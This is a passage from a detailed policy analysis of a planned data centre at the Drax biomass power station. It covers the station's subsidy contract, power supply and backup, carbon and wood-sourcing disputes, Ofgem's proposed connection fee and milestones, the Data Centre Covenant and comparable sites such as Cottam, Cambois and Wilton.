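Backup is harder to arrange. Drax could plan around maintenance by running a different unit, but any unit can fail without warning, and a cold replacement takes hours to start. The data centre's batteries would usually run down within minutes, and it would then have to use its own backup generators or draw up to 500 MW from the grid, five times as much as Phase 1. If the customer wanted a firm right to that power, network planners would have to reserve capacity for it even if the data centre used it on only a few days a year. Behind-the-meter supply therefore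 avoids the queue completely only if the customer can do without firm backup from the grid.

Drax could narrow the gap by running two units at part load. If each produced 400 MW, the data centre would take 500 MW and the grid 300 MW. If one unit failed, the other could increase its output to cover the data centre, and the grid would briefly supply the shortfall. But Drax would burn more wood and would have to sell the extra 300 MW even when prices were low. Drax's announcement doesn't give an import figure for the later phases.

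### The contract for 2027 to 2031

Drax's *Low-carbon dispatchable CfD contract agreement* (2025) announced that the company had signed a Contract for Difference (CfD) with the Low Carbon Contracts Company (LCCC), the government-owned company that manages these contracts. The contract covers all four units from April 2027 to March 2031 and about 6 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 6 million MWh, a year.

The top-up is meant to bring the price Drax receives up to a fixed "strike price" of £109.90/MWh in 2012 prices. The provisional terms had set the strike price at £113, or £155 in 2023–24 prices according to Pocklington (2025), the senior official at the energy department. On the same conversion, the final price is about £151. Drax said the price was reduced because exchange rates had made its fuel cheaper.

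The top-up for each season is the strike price minus an average market price set before the season starts. If that average were £80, Drax would receive £71 for every MWh within the limit, whatever price it sold the power for. If it sold power for £130 on a winter evening, it would earn £201 per MWh. On a windy afternoon when power sold for £30, it would earn £101, which might not cover its costs. Drax therefore has a reason to run when electricity is scarce and stop when it is plentiful.

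The contract also subsidises output only up to 38% of the station's maximum in winter and 16% in summer, which averages 27% over the year. The station must produce at least 33% in winter and 11% in summer or pay for the shortfall. These figures are from the provisional terms, but Drax reported no significant changes in the final contract.

A data centre needs a very different pattern of supply. At 16% of capacity in summer, the station's output averages 413 MW, less than a 500 MW data centre would use by itself.

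### Who has to agree

Drax may sell unlimited unsubsidised power above the 6 TWh, but until its contract ends it needs permission to send any of its biomass power directly to a data centre on the site. The contract allows it to request this for up to 500 MW. In *Drax Power*, a written answer, the energy minister Michael Shanks (2026) said that the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero would assess a request with the LCCC, considering security of supply, value for money and sustainability.

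Drax and the government have not said how much weight each criterion would carry or how long a decision would take. They also have not said whether power for the data centre would count towards the 6 TWh, which could decide whether the deal is good value. The Subsidy Advice Unit (2025), part of the competition regulator, put the subsidy at about £470m a year, or roughly £78 per MWh. If the data centre's electricity qualified, electricity customers could pay more than £340m a year towards its supply. Ministers would find that very hard to defend, so any permission would probably exclude the subsidy.

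The contract also requires Drax to return 30% of annual profits above £160m and 60% of those above £210m, averaged over the four years. If profits from the data centre counted, consumers would get a share of them, which would help Drax's case on value for money.

The permission would last only a short part of the data centre's life. If Phase 2 opened at the start of 2029, it would have 27 months before the CfD ended in March 2031. Lenders usually want a customer to commit for ten years or more, so they would need to know how Drax expected to keep the station open after that.

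### How much electricity the station has to offer

A 500 MW data centre running at full power all year would use 500 MW × 8,760 hours, or about 4.4 TWh. All four biomass units running without a break would produce 22.8 TWh.

| | TWh a year | Share of maximum output |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW data centre | 4.4 | 19% |
| Minimum output under the CfD | About 5 | 22% |
| Subsidised output under the CfD | About 6 | 26% |
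| Subsidised output plus a 500 MW data centre | 10.4 | 46% |
| Biomass output, 2019 to 2023 | 11.5 to 14.1 | 50% to 62% |
| Drax Group's renewable output, 2025 | 15.0 | 66% |
| All four units running all year | 22.8 | 100% |

The minimum and the figures for 2019 to 2023 are from Argus Media's *Utility Drax outlook strong to 2031 on deal with UK gov* (2025). The 2025 figure is from Bioenergy Insight's *Drax posts record renewable generation* (2026) and covers the whole group, including its hydroelectric stations.

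Drax's figure of "c.30%" of baseload implies that the station could produce 20 TWh a year after maintenance and breakdowns, or 88% of its theoretical maximum. The government's 27% limit is a share of that maximum, so the two percentages represent almost the same amount of electricity.

Drax has enough generating capacity to supply Phase 2 over a full year. If the data centre's supply came on top of the 6 TWh, the station would still produce about 30% less than the group did in 2025. If it came out of the 6 TWh, only 1.6 TWh would remain for everyone else, far below the minimum the government wanted for the public system.

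Phase 3 would use much more. If the full site drew 1 GW and Phase 1 stayed on the grid, the station would have to supply 900 MW, or 7.9 TWh a year. That would take two units, with a third available in case one failed.

### Whether the public would lose dependable power

The government agreed to keep supporting Drax largely because it can generate on cold, still evenings. NESO advised that Great Britain would not have a secure supply between 2027 and 2031 if it lost other sources of power as well as its large biomass stations. The alternatives carried a greater risk of not being ready in time. *Minister Shanks to ESNZ Committee 26th February* says the government could therefore buy 2.2 GW less in the capacity market, the auctions that pay power stations to be available when supplies are tight.

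On such an evening, all four units could send 2,580 MW to the grid. With 500 MW going to the data centre, the grid would get 2,080 MW. The 2.2 GW figure is about 85% of the station's capacity, to allow for breakdowns. On the same basis, the government might have to buy about 430 MW more elsewhere.

Drax says that its role in security of supply "will remain unchanged" and that the data centre would use "existing and underutilised generation capacity". This is a good argument for most of the year, because the CfD would leave much of the station idle, but not for the few evenings when the system needs every unit. A 500 MW data centre elsewhere in Britain would add just as much to demand on those evenings. At Drax, however, a private contract might give the data centre priority for power from a station that the public was paying to keep available.

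The government could deal with this by making the data centre switch to its own generators, or reduce its computing, whenever NESO warned of a shortage. Drax has not said whether the partners would accept such a condition. The condition would suit a customer training AI models, who can often pause the work, better than one running a hospital's computer systems.

Drax has a stronger argument for the years after 2031. The energy department told the Subsidy Advice Unit that Drax would lose money without a subsidy and would most likely close, although the unit asked for better evidence. A data centre that paid the station's full costs could keep it open without a subsidy. According to Stan, Gardiner said the later phases would secure the station's future "for another 50 years". However, the government called burning biomass without capturing the carbon "not a long-term solution" in the Department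 for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement by the Secretary of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2025). The government also said that Drax would not generate when renewable power was abundant, which is hard to reconcile with supplying a data centre day and night.

### Who would pay for the network

Power from Drax looks expensive compared with the wholesale price. The Subsidy Advice Unit describes the strike price as what Drax needs to cover its costs and earn a permitted return. At £151/MWh, a 500 MW data centre would pay about £660m a year. It would pay £350m at a market price of around £80/MWh, the figure given in Carbon Brief's *UK renewables enjoy record year in 2025*. Drax could probably charge less than £151 if its units ran for more hours, because it would spread its fixed costs over more electricity.

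The price of about £218/MWh that very large business users pay for grid electricity includes taxes, network charges and levies that fund government energy schemes. A behind-the-meter customer can avoid some of these, particularly those that suppliers charge on each MWh from the grid. Every £10/MWh avoided would save a 500 MW data centre about £44m a year. Drax did not specify in its announcement which charges would apply to Phase 2, so the total saving is uncertain.

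Most of these costs would remain. The network companies would still have to maintain their lines, and the government would still have to pay generators under existing contracts. Other customers would therefore pay more than if the data centre bought all its power from the grid.

The partners could answer that they should not pay for lines they do not use, and that other customers lose nothing if the data centre would otherwise go to another country. That is reasonable if the site can run without the grid. If the site relies on 500 MW of firm backup, the network needs almost the same capacity whether the data centre uses that backup for ten hours a year or all year, so a charge based only on the MWh it took would be far too low.

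### The dispute in the United States

American regulators have dealt with this argument at the Susquehanna nuclear station in Pennsylvania. Its owner, Talen Energy, wanted to increase direct supply to an Amazon data centre next door from 300 MW to 480 MW. Two utility companies, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected that the arrangement could shift up to $140m a year in network costs to other customers. Talen disputed the figure and argued that the data centre would not use the transmission network.

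The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected the change by two votes to one in November 2024, finding that the regional grid operator, PJM, had not justified the special terms. In 2025, Talen and Amazon agreed on a larger supply of up to 1,920 MW and planned to move it in front of the meter.

In December 2025 FERC ruled that PJM's rules for data centres beside power stations were unfair because they were unclear, and ordered PJM to write new ones. Under the ruling, a customer can contract for a fixed amount of firm grid power below its total demand, but must then keep its grid use within that amount. It can also choose a service that the operator may interrupt. Customers therefore have to decide how much backup they want and pay for it.

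The same approach would suit Drax. For example, the partners could buy 100 MW of firm backup for the most important computers and accept interruptions to the rest. The effect on public supply would be different. A nuclear station normally runs all the time, so supplying a data centre reduces what it sends to the grid, whereas much of Drax's supply would come from units that would otherwise be idle.

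### The carbon dispute

Burning wood releases carbon dioxide, much as burning coal does. Drax and the government call the power low-carbon because growing trees absorb carbon dioxide, and because some of the wood is sawmill waste and branches that would have rotted or burned anyway. Under international accounting rules, countries count the carbon when the trees are felled, so the emissions from burning the wood do not appear in the energy sector's total. Critics reply that new trees can take decades to absorb the carbon dioxide released by burning old ones, and that pellet makers also use whole trees.

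The method of counting changes the result enormously. For the 4.4 TWh that a 500 MW data centre would use in a year:

| Source and method | Carbon dioxide (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Biomass, counting only the supply chain, at the new legal limit | 0.6 |
| A modern gas-fired station, counting only the chimney | About 1.6 |
| Biomass, counting only the chimney | About 4 to 5 |

The first row uses the CfD's limit of 36.6 grams per megajoule of electricity for harvesting, drying and transporting the wood, down from 55.6 grams. The gas figure assumes 0.37 tonnes per MWh. The last row uses emissions figures from Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026), which reported that the government hoped to halve the station's emissions to 6.6 million tonnes a year. Whether biomass is much better or much worse than gas depends on whether the forests fully replace the carbon soon enough.

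Byline Times argued that the data centre would push the station's emissions back up to about 11 million tonnes. That is at the high end of what Phase 2 would produce if its supply came on top of the 6 TWh, but below the station's recent emissions of about 13 million tonnes. The figure does not apply to Phase 1, which would run on grid power. The Stop Burning Trees Coalition cites an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that supplying a full 1 GW would burn 4.9 million tonnes of wood and emit 8.6 million tonnes of carbon a year. Drax's own North American mills made a record 4.2 million tonnes of pellets in 2025.

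Drax's *Government support for low-carbon dispatchable generation from 2027* says that the company's output under the CfD will save about 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over four years by replacing more polluting power stations. This saving is possible only if the chimney emissions are not counted. The Subsidy Advice Unit did not decide who was right, but it told the energy department to provide better evidence that sustainably sourced biomass is low-carbon.

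### Where the wood comes from

Drax's sourcing record has made the carbon claim harder to trust. In 2022 BBC *Panorama* accused Drax of using wood from valuable old forests in Canada. In 2024 Ofgem found that Drax had reported inadequate data on its Canadian wood, and the company paid £25m. Ofgem found no evidence that Drax had received subsidies wrongly. A government submission published by UK Parliament (2025) described a further independent audit of the data.

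The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, opened its own investigation in 2025. In February 2026, a cross-party group of politicians asked for a review of the subsidy. Their letter, Jenny Jones' *Drax internal emails and FCA investigation* (2026), says that newly released emails suggest Drax may have knowingly misled the government, Ofgem and investors about the *Panorama* allegations. In a House of Lords exchange published by Westminster Brief, a minister replied to similar criticism that the report under discussion did not say Drax had sourced old-forest timber. The minister added that Drax's pellet plant took wood from third parties, and that this wood might include old-forest timber with or without the company's knowledge.

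Drax has welcomed the stricter rules that start in April 2027. All its wood must then come from sustainable sources, up from 70% now, and wood from primary and old-growth forests will not qualify for subsidy. In another answer titled *Drax Power*, from April 2026, Shanks (2026) said that the government could in some circumstances lower the strike price or end the contract if Drax had misrepresented information used to set that price.

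For the years of the CfD, the government's answers contradict Byline Times' claim that supplying a data centre would let Drax avoid the sustainability standards. Shanks (2025) explained in *Drax Group* that the company's generation must comply with the terms of its subsidy agreements, and in January 2026 he added that the new criteria would apply "regardless of the supply arrangements".

Enforcement could still be weaker for the data centre's share. The main penalty is to withdraw the subsidy for a consignment of wood that breaks the rules, which would cost Drax nothing on power that received no subsidy. The LCCC could end the whole contract after repeated serious breaches, but the contract expires in March 2031. Phase 3 would start after that, so the government would need new rules to hold the wood burned for it to the same standard.

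## How Ofgem and the government are changing the rules

The rules for connecting data centres will probably change before Phase 1 opens. The 2025 reform barely shortened the demand queue, so Ofgem, the government and NESO are preparing another reform with three parts, called Curate, Plan and Connect. Curate would remove speculative data-centre projects from the queue. Plan would let projects the government considers strategic go ahead of others. Connect would offer new kinds of connection, including high-voltage lines and substations that customers build for themselves.

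Ofgem leads on Curate and the government on Plan. Both can act faster than usual because the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 lets them rewrite industry rules and existing connection agreements directly. CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026) gives December 2028 as the end date for these powers. The Act allows changes only to improve how connections are managed, which can include changing the order in which projects connect.

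Ofgem consulted on Curate until 16 September 2026 and planned to decide later in the year. On 20 November, Anthony at GridteamAI still described the main measure, a fee, as proposed, and Ofgem does not appear to have announced a decision by the end of November.

### The commitment fee

Ofgem wants developers of large data centres to guarantee between £237,500 and £712,500 per requested megawatt as soon as they accept a connection offer. A developer would get the money back once its data centre was connected and energised. It would lose the whole amount if it withdrew or broke the rules, and if it reduced its capacity, it would lose the share for the megawatts it gave up. Ofgem would use the forfeited money to lower network charges for other customers.

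The fee would apply to projects of 40 MW or more that connect to the transmission network, or that connect to the distribution network and need a Transmission Entry Assessment. Projects above 40 MW account for 99% of the capacity in the data-centre queue.

Ofgem calculated the range by taking 2.5% and 7.5% of its average construction cost of £9.5m per MW. For a 100 MW data centre, the developer would have to guarantee:

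- 100 MW × £237,500 = £23.75m at the lower rate;
- 100 MW × £712,500 = £71.25m at the higher rate.

Applying for ten such sites now costs about £400,000. Under the proposal, a developer would have to guarantee at least £237.5m to accept all ten offers. A large technology company could afford that, but a land speculator would probably have to choose its best one or two sites.

Even at the lower rate, the lowest British fee would be more than four times the highest foreign fee that Ofgem cites. Those fees are €40,000 per MW in Spain, $50,000 in Texas and about $70,000 in Georgia. Ofgem says the Spanish fee seems to have had only a limited effect on the data-centre queue there, and that the American fees are too recent to judge. It also accepts that no formula can produce the right percentage, and calls the choice a matter of "regulatory judgement".

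Ofgem compared three designs for a returnable fee, scoring each out of five on four aims:

| Design | Deters weak projects | Encourages early withdrawal | Encourages progress | Simple to run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full amount held until energisation | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Full amount at first, returned in stages | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Small amount at first, increasing later | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

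Ofgem chose to hold the full fee until energisation. Without the scores for simplicity, all three designs would score 11, so the choice depends on how much Ofgem values easy administration. In an earlier consultation, 36 respondents supported a fee that increased over time and 31 supported returning it in stages, while only 18 supported the design Ofgem chose.

That design also gives a developer little reason to abandon a failing project once it has provided the guarantee, because it would lose the money. Ofgem would therefore let existing developers leave without paying the fee before it takes effect. The size of the queue soon after the fee starts would be a good indication of how many projects were speculative.

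### What the fee would cost a serious developer

A developer that finishes its data centre gets the guarantee back, but its money may be tied up for years. Ofgem estimated the effect on the net present value of a hypothetical 100 MW project, assuming that the developer deposits cash at the end of 2026:

| Connection year | No fee | Fee at 2.5% | Fee at 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | £210m | £205m | £192m |
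| 2032 | £163m | £153m | £131m |
| 2035 | £127m | £113m | £84m |

At the higher rate, a project connecting in 2035 would lose about a third of its value, even though it might be waiting only because the network needs reinforcement. Its annual return would fall from 14.7% to 13%. Ofgem does not consider this a material problem for viable projects, and notes that a developer could use a bank letter of credit or a bond, which would usually cost less than using cash.

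The law firm Slaughter and May is less confident. Its *Pay to Stay* (2026) predicts that Curate will become "an outright cull" and leaves open how viable projects will fare. Ofgem (2026) said it wants a queue of projects that are "both viable and capable of progressing to connection" and has not set a target for how many projects to remove.

Serious developers could still benefit if the fee shortened their wait. In Ofgem's model, a project that paid the higher rate and connected in 2032 would be worth £131m, compared with £127m if it paid no fee and connected in 2035. Projects that need new transmission lines might pay the fee without connecting any sooner. techUK, which represents many of the companies that would pay, agrees that most of the queued projects will never connect and must be removed, but wants Ofgem to avoid overburdening viable ones.

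The fee would add to the securities that developers already provide for transmission works. In July 2026 the industry panel that oversees the connection rules unanimously recommended the pending change that would cut those securities to an average of about £2m for a 100 MW site around the time of signing. With both the fee and that change, the developer of a typical 100 MW site would have to guarantee roughly £26m to £73m in total, compared with a median of about £75m now. If Ofgem introduced the fee without changing the securities, the total would be about £99m to £146m.

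Developers on sites that need little reinforcement would pay more either way, because their current securities may be as low as £9m. Drax could be one of them if the network around the power station has enough spare capacity for the data centre.

### The fee and the £2.5bn budget

If the fee applied to all 100 MW of Phase 1, the guarantee would equal about 1% to 3% of the £2.5bn Brookfield expects to spend. This is lower than Ofgem's 2.5% to 7.5% because Brookfield's estimate works out at £25m per MW, more than two and a half times Ofgem's average.

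The chips probably explain most of the difference. Ofgem does not specify whether its £9.5m includes them, but its financial model allows only 1% of the project cost a year for maintenance. That might be enough to maintain a building and its cooling equipment, but not to replace chips that become outdated in about five years. If computing hardware makes up £1.4bn of Phase 1, as Brookfield's worldwide split suggests, about £1.1bn is left for everything else. That is about £11m per MW, close to the £10.3m average that developers of 100–500 MW transmission projects reported.

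Ofgem would base every developer's fee on the same average cost so that nobody could lower theirs by understating their budget. This would help an expensive AI project. If Ofgem instead applied its percentages to Phase 1's actual budget, the guarantee would be between £62.5m and £187.5m.

The fee would depend on the size of the connection. If the "100MW of compute capacity" excludes cooling and losses, and the site needs 120 MW from the grid, the guarantee would be £28.5m to £85.5m.

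Providing the money in cash for nine months would cost the partners only about £1.4m to £4.3m, at the 8% cost of finance assumed earlier for an empty site. The greater risk is losing all of it because the council refuses planning permission or Radiant cannot find a tenant. Ofgem's proposed exemptions cover neither case. Drax and its partners would have to agree who bears that risk, particularly if Drax remains NESO's customer.

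Ofgem would exempt projects due to energise within six months of the fee's introduction. If Phase 1 needs grid power by the end of December 2027, it would be exempt only if the fee started at the end of June 2027 or later. Ofgem intended to decide in 2026, so the partners cannot count on a start that late.

### Proving that a project is real

Developers can now satisfy the queue's entry test with little more than land rights. Ofgem would leave that test alone but require more evidence after a developer signs its offer. The new milestones would apply to data centres with at least 10 MW of computing equipment, in addition to the existing deadlines for planning and construction:

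| What the developer must show | Deadline for a project due in 2–3 years | Deadline for a project due in 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| A business model and a non-binding agreement with a customer or operator | 6 months after signing | 6 months after signing |
| Orders for transformers, switchgear or similar equipment | 12 months before connection | 30 months before connection |
| Finance, a certified design and, if it will lease or sell the site, a binding customer contract | 9 months before connection | 18 months before connection |

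A developer that missed a deadline could lose its place in the queue.

Ofgem favours requiring the binding contract to cover at least 20% of the computing capacity for at least one year, which a single customer could meet. It also considered accepting a contract of any size, or requiring 50%, which would be stronger evidence of demand but harder to meet for operators that rent space to many small customers.

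A developer could prove it has the money with an investment-grade credit rating or a legally enforceable guarantee. A parent company's rating would count only if the parent had committed support to that project. An independent assessor would have to certify the design against one of three recognised standards, such as TIA-942, which covers a data centre's building, power, cooling and communications.

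Some developers told Ofgem that customers would not sign without certainty about the connection. In response, Ofgem would wait until the developer has an offer, accept a non-binding agreement at first and ask for a contract later. That seems reasonable for a project due in three years, but for one due in 2037, a company would have to express interest in computing capacity a decade ahead, and an agreement made that early might mean very little. Until 2034, the developer would not have to prove that it had ordered equipment, so the fee would be the main deterrent.

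Phase 1 has the opposite problem, because it is due to open too soon for Ofgem's timetable, which starts with projects due in two to three years. The partners had less than 17 months when they announced the plan. If the deadlines for two- to three-year projects applied and grid power had to be ready by the end of December 2027, the partners would have to order equipment by the end of December 2026 and have finance and a certified design by the end of March 2027. Without those deadlines, they could wait until the end of April 2027 to secure a tenant and planning permission, start a 10-month build at the end of May, and still open by the end of March 2028. NESO would probably have to agree a shorter set of deadlines.

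It is also unclear what evidence about customers the partners would have to provide. Ofgem proposes separate requirements for developers that will operate a data centre themselves and those that will lease or sell it. Self-operators would not need a binding customer contract. Radiant looks like a self-operator, because it would run the computers and sell access to them. But if Drax holds the connection agreement, the operator would be a company in a different group, so Drax might have to meet the requirement for a lease or sale. A developer could switch between the two routes only once.

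### A data centre at a working power station

Ofgem wrote its proposals mainly for projects that are waiting to connect. Drax has been connected for decades, so some of the rules fit it awkwardly:

| Possible situation at Drax | Ofgem's proposed rule | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 uses import capacity the station already holds | The fee runs from acceptance of an offer until energisation | Whether there would be a new offer, and when energisation would occur at a site that is already live |
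| Drax applies for more import capacity | A project that becomes a data centre must pay the fee and may lose its queue position | Whether this covers adding a data centre to a working power station |
| The station and data centre share a connection | The fee applies only to the data centre's share | How to divide import capacity that the biomass units also need to start |
| The biomass units supply Phase 2 | The fee depends on the connection capacity requested | Whether only the grid backup would count |

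The rule for sites with more than one use (Ofgem calls them hybrid projects) should protect Drax from paying for the station's full 4 GW. The biomass units would presumably not face the separate fee for new generators, because they already operate.

Ofgem aimed the change-of-use rule partly at developers who switch from batteries to data centres. They would have to pay, and might have to give up the connection date that made the switch attractive. If Drax submits a modification application, it would probably have to pay too, but it is unclear what losing a queue position would mean for a station that is already running. The new import might join the queue as a separate request.

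If Drax already has enough import capacity, it may be able to start Phase 1 without accepting a new offer. Under the current wording, the data centre would then seem to be exempt from the fee, although Ofgem could change this in the final rules. An exemption would make some sense because Drax would not be holding capacity that somebody else was waiting for. However, another owner of an old industrial site could use the same exemption to reserve unused import capacity for a data centre it might never build.

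Backup for Phase 2 could be much more expensive. A request for 500 MW of firm grid power would require a guarantee of about £119m to £356m, even if the data centre normally ran on the station's own electricity. This would give the partners another reason to accept interruptible backup.

### Who gets the freed capacity

When a speculative project leaves the queue, NESO has to decide who can use the freed capacity. In March 2026 the UK Government consulted on better aligning data-centre connections with the energy system. According to Burges Salmon, NESO would have to reserve capacity for any project the government designated as "strategic demand" and give it capacity from projects that failed.

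Mondaq's *AI Growth Zones in the UK to promote AI data centre investment* distinguishes reallocation, which gives a strategic project priority when another project leaves the queue, from reservation, which holds capacity at a particular connection point until the strategic project is ready. Suppose a 200 MW data centre near Selby refused to pay the fee and left the queue. NESO could reallocate 100 MW to Drax even if another developer had been waiting longer. If Drax needed more time, NESO could instead reserve the 100 MW, and no other developer could count on it in the meantime.

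The energy minister, Michael Shanks, defended tighter rules by blaming speculative applications for the queue's exponential growth, in remarks quoted by the energy company GridBeyond. This is a stronger reason to remove weak projects than to choose between good ones. The Developer's *Government scraps public consultation on data centres and major infrastructure projects* warns that prioritising data centres could delay electricity for new housing. Homes connect to local networks, but these often depend on the same transmission substations as a large data centre. The risk is greatest with reserved capacity, because it may go unused for years.

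### The Data Centre Covenant

HM Treasury published the Data Centre Covenant on 28 October 2026, the day of the Autumn Budget. Woollacott (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*, described the Budget package as an attempt to support the industry while keeping local communities on side. The government encourages all data centres to meet five tests, but only "strategic" ones that want its help have to:

| Test | What the government expects |
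|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Pay for all the energy costs the site creates and make credible commitments for the grid capacity requested |
| Local communities | Agree a Local Benefit Plan, with "substantial investment" linked to the size of the site |
| Environment | Use energy and water efficiently, reuse heat where there is a viable customer, and publish annual reports |
| Jobs | Create local jobs and apprenticeships, favour UK suppliers and contribute to British AI hardware |
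| Security | Provide reliable computing for the health service and other public services, and work with the National Cyber Security Centre |

The environmental test includes a target for Power Usage Effectiveness, which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. New sites should achieve 1.3 or lower. A 100 MW site at 1.3 would have about 77 MW for its computers. The earlier estimate of 640 racks at Drax assumed a ratio of 1.2, which would meet the target.

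Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) describes the help on offer. The Minister for AI would chair a Ministerial Control Centre, with support from Treasury and energy ministers. For sites of "sufficient strategic value", the government would:

- reserve and reallocate grid capacity;
- work with NESO and the network companies to find places that may have capacity before 2030;
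- help strategic data centres take over connection contracts that other data centres hold for dates before 2030;
- in exceptional cases, allow temporary generation on the site until the grid connection is ready.

If Drax lacks import rights, reserved or reallocated capacity would help Phase 1 most. A transferred contract would help only if the capacity was close enough for Drax to use. Using the power station for temporary generation would mean running a biomass unit day and night and sending most of its output to the grid. Until 2031, Drax would also need the government's consent under its subsidy contract.

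Drax says its plan fits the Covenant, but no official decision appears to confirm this. The government has praised the investment, but this praise does not give the project strategic status. The government had not defined "strategic" when it published the Covenant, but promised further criteria "in due course". Until it publishes them, Drax can compare its plan only with the general tests.

On that basis, the Drax project's case is mixed. The partners expect to set up a community fund, but have not announced an amount. In Phase 1, the data centre would pay for grid electricity like other large users, but in later phases it might avoid charges that other customers would then have to cover. Radiant has British software from Ori, but plans to use chips from Nvidia, an American company, so its contribution to British AI hardware is less obvious.

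### Objections to the Covenant

Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reports that lawyers think faster connections could help, but complain that developers cannot yet tell what conditions they would have to meet, which could complicate investment decisions. An investor in Phase 1 would not want to rely on priority that the government might later refuse, or budget for a Local Benefit Plan without knowing what counts as "substantial".

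*Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) points to projects held up in planning, a delay that faster grid connections would not solve. The Covenant also promises support with planning, and the government has published a draft national policy statement for large data centres. But even with guaranteed grid access, the Drax project would still need the council's permission.

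Environmental campaigners think the tests are too weak. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland told Alexander (2026) that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". She argued that Britain was welcoming very large data centres while other countries were restricting data centres' use of energy and other resources. Bot Mutiny found no stated penalty for failing a test.

HM Treasury argues that existing law already covers water use, noise, air quality and pollution, and that the Covenant goes further. It also expects new demand to spread the fixed costs of the energy system over more customers. That could lower other people's bills if data centres use existing lines, but bills could rise if data centres need expensive new lines and do not pay the full cost.

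The government can withhold help from a strategic project that fails the tests, but this influences only developers who need the help. If Drax already has its import rights, it could open Phase 1 without strategic status. Another developer might promise heat reuse and apprenticeships to get an earlier connection, then do less once the site was running. The government could prevent this by putting the promises into a contract, but it has not explained how it would enforce them.

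### Discounts in AI Growth Zones

The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, areas it considers suitable for data centres of more than 500 MW. It has promised them faster grid connections and, in some regions, cheaper electricity. According to ServerNews, the government rejected the bid to make Drax an AI Growth Zone.

Baker McKenzie's *UK Government policy paper delivering AI Growth Zones* (2026) lists the planned discounts for a 500 MW data centre. If the site ran at full power all year, they would be worth:

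| Region | Discount per MWh | Annual saving |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | £24 | £105m |
| Cumbria | £16 | £70m |
| North East England | £14 | £61m |

The government plans to introduce the discounts in April 2027, if Parliament passes the legislation in time. The discounts are largest where wind farms often produce more power than the lines can carry south. A data centre there can use some of the surplus, which reduces payments to wind farms for switching off. Yorkshire has some of the same advantage but is not on the list.

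Drax's *Data centres to receive energy bill support from 2027*, an article for energy customers, explains that the data centres would be exempt from part of the wider system's costs. The government intends this to add nothing to other customers' bills, which is possible only if placing a data centre in the zone saves the system at least as much as the discount costs. The saving will be smaller if the data centre runs at full power on calm days, when there is no surplus wind power.

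A discount at the North East rate would save Phase 1 about £12m a year at full power. This is small compared with its £2.5bn cost, but could matter to a tenant choosing between similar sites. CMS point out that the government reserves the discounts for Growth Zones, but other measures may be open to strategic projects elsewhere. Drax could therefore get priority for a grid connection without being in a zone.

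### New kinds of connection

Under Connect, customers would have more choice over who builds their connection and how much certainty they get. The UK Government has said it is working with Ofgem on ways for developers in Growth Zones to build their own high-voltage equipment. This would spare developers the wait for the transmission owner's construction teams, but they would take on the cost and the risk of delay. A Connections Accelerator Service would also help Growth Zones and other important projects that are struggling with the connections process.

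Hogan Lovells list other options that Ofgem is exploring. With a ramped connection, a data centre's capacity increases in steps as the operator fills the building. With a non-firm connection, the network company can reduce the supply when the network is short of capacity. A self-supply connection relies partly on the customer's own generation.

Drax's plan resembles several of these. Drax would reuse high-voltage transformers on the site, could open the data centre in stages, and would supply the later phases from its own generators. A non-firm connection might also let Phase 1 open before any reinforcement is complete, if its backup generators can run for longer than an ordinary power cut or its tenant is willing to reduce computing when the network is short of capacity.

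## How other data centres are getting power sooner

Few developers own a working power station, so most cannot copy Drax's plan for Phase 1. Some are trying closed stations and old industrial sites instead. Others want to burn gas on site until their grid connection is ready, or to connect early by agreeing to use less power when the network is busy.

### Other power-station sites

EDF, the French state-owned energy company, closed its 2 GW coal station at Cottam in Nottinghamshire in 2019. It now plans data centres there, followed by four small nuclear reactors. At Cambois in Northumberland, the American company QTS is developing a campus on the site of the former Blyth Power Station. In Teesside, the utility company Sembcorp is offering land at Wilton International, a chemicals site with its own gas, biomass and waste-burning power plants.

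| Site | Full size | Grid connection | Target dates | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottam | Up to 1 GW | Next to a substation with eight 400,000-volt circuits | Two 500 MW phases from the early 2030s | In development |
| Cambois | Up to 720 MW | Needs a larger substation, then a second one | First phase around 2029, last in 2035 | Site works began in October 2025 |
| Wilton | 1 GW | Existing 240 MW connection | No opening date | Looking for a tenant in April 2026 |

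When EDF announced the Cottam plan in September 2025, it promoted the site's grid connections. But in a later letter to NESO, *Supporting evidence for project designation at Cottam*, EDF wrote that it needed a Gate 2 agreement for the reactors before it could secure customers and decide whether to invest. This suggests that the coal station's export agreement lapsed, or at least that EDF cannot rely on it.

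EDF also expects the reactors to need little grid reinforcement, because they would export less power than the coal station did. NESO replied in its *Consultation on decision in relation to application for project designation* (2026) that it could not confirm this until National Grid Electricity Transmission had assessed it in detail. Even if EDF is right about exports, the data centre would need the network to bring power in. It would open several years before the reactors, which EDF hopes to start in 2036 or 2037, so it would presumably draw its power from the grid at first, like Phase 1 at Drax. But each of its two phases would need five times as much power as Drax's Phase 1.

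Cambois is further ahead. Data Centre Review's *QTS starts enabling works for huge Cambois data centre campus* (2025) put the investment at around £10bn for up to 10 buildings. The council has approved the first of five construction phases, according to BBC News' *First phase of data centre works given go-ahead*, and Place North East's *Plans in for first phase of Cambois Data Centre Campus* said that phase would be finished around 2029. However, QTS cannot simply reuse the old power station's connection. National Grid must first extend Blyth substation to connect the campus and new offshore wind power, according to its *About the project*. It has all the consents for the extension and plans to start work this winter. It will also build a second substation nearby.

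Wilton is the closest match to Drax, because it has a live grid connection and working generators. Sembcorp's partner, Digital Reef, told Reuters that reaching 1 GW would take eight to ten years and cost about £15bn, the Cyprus Mail reported. The article does not specify whether the 240 MW is for import or export, or how much of it the site's existing industrial customers use.

### What makes an old site useful

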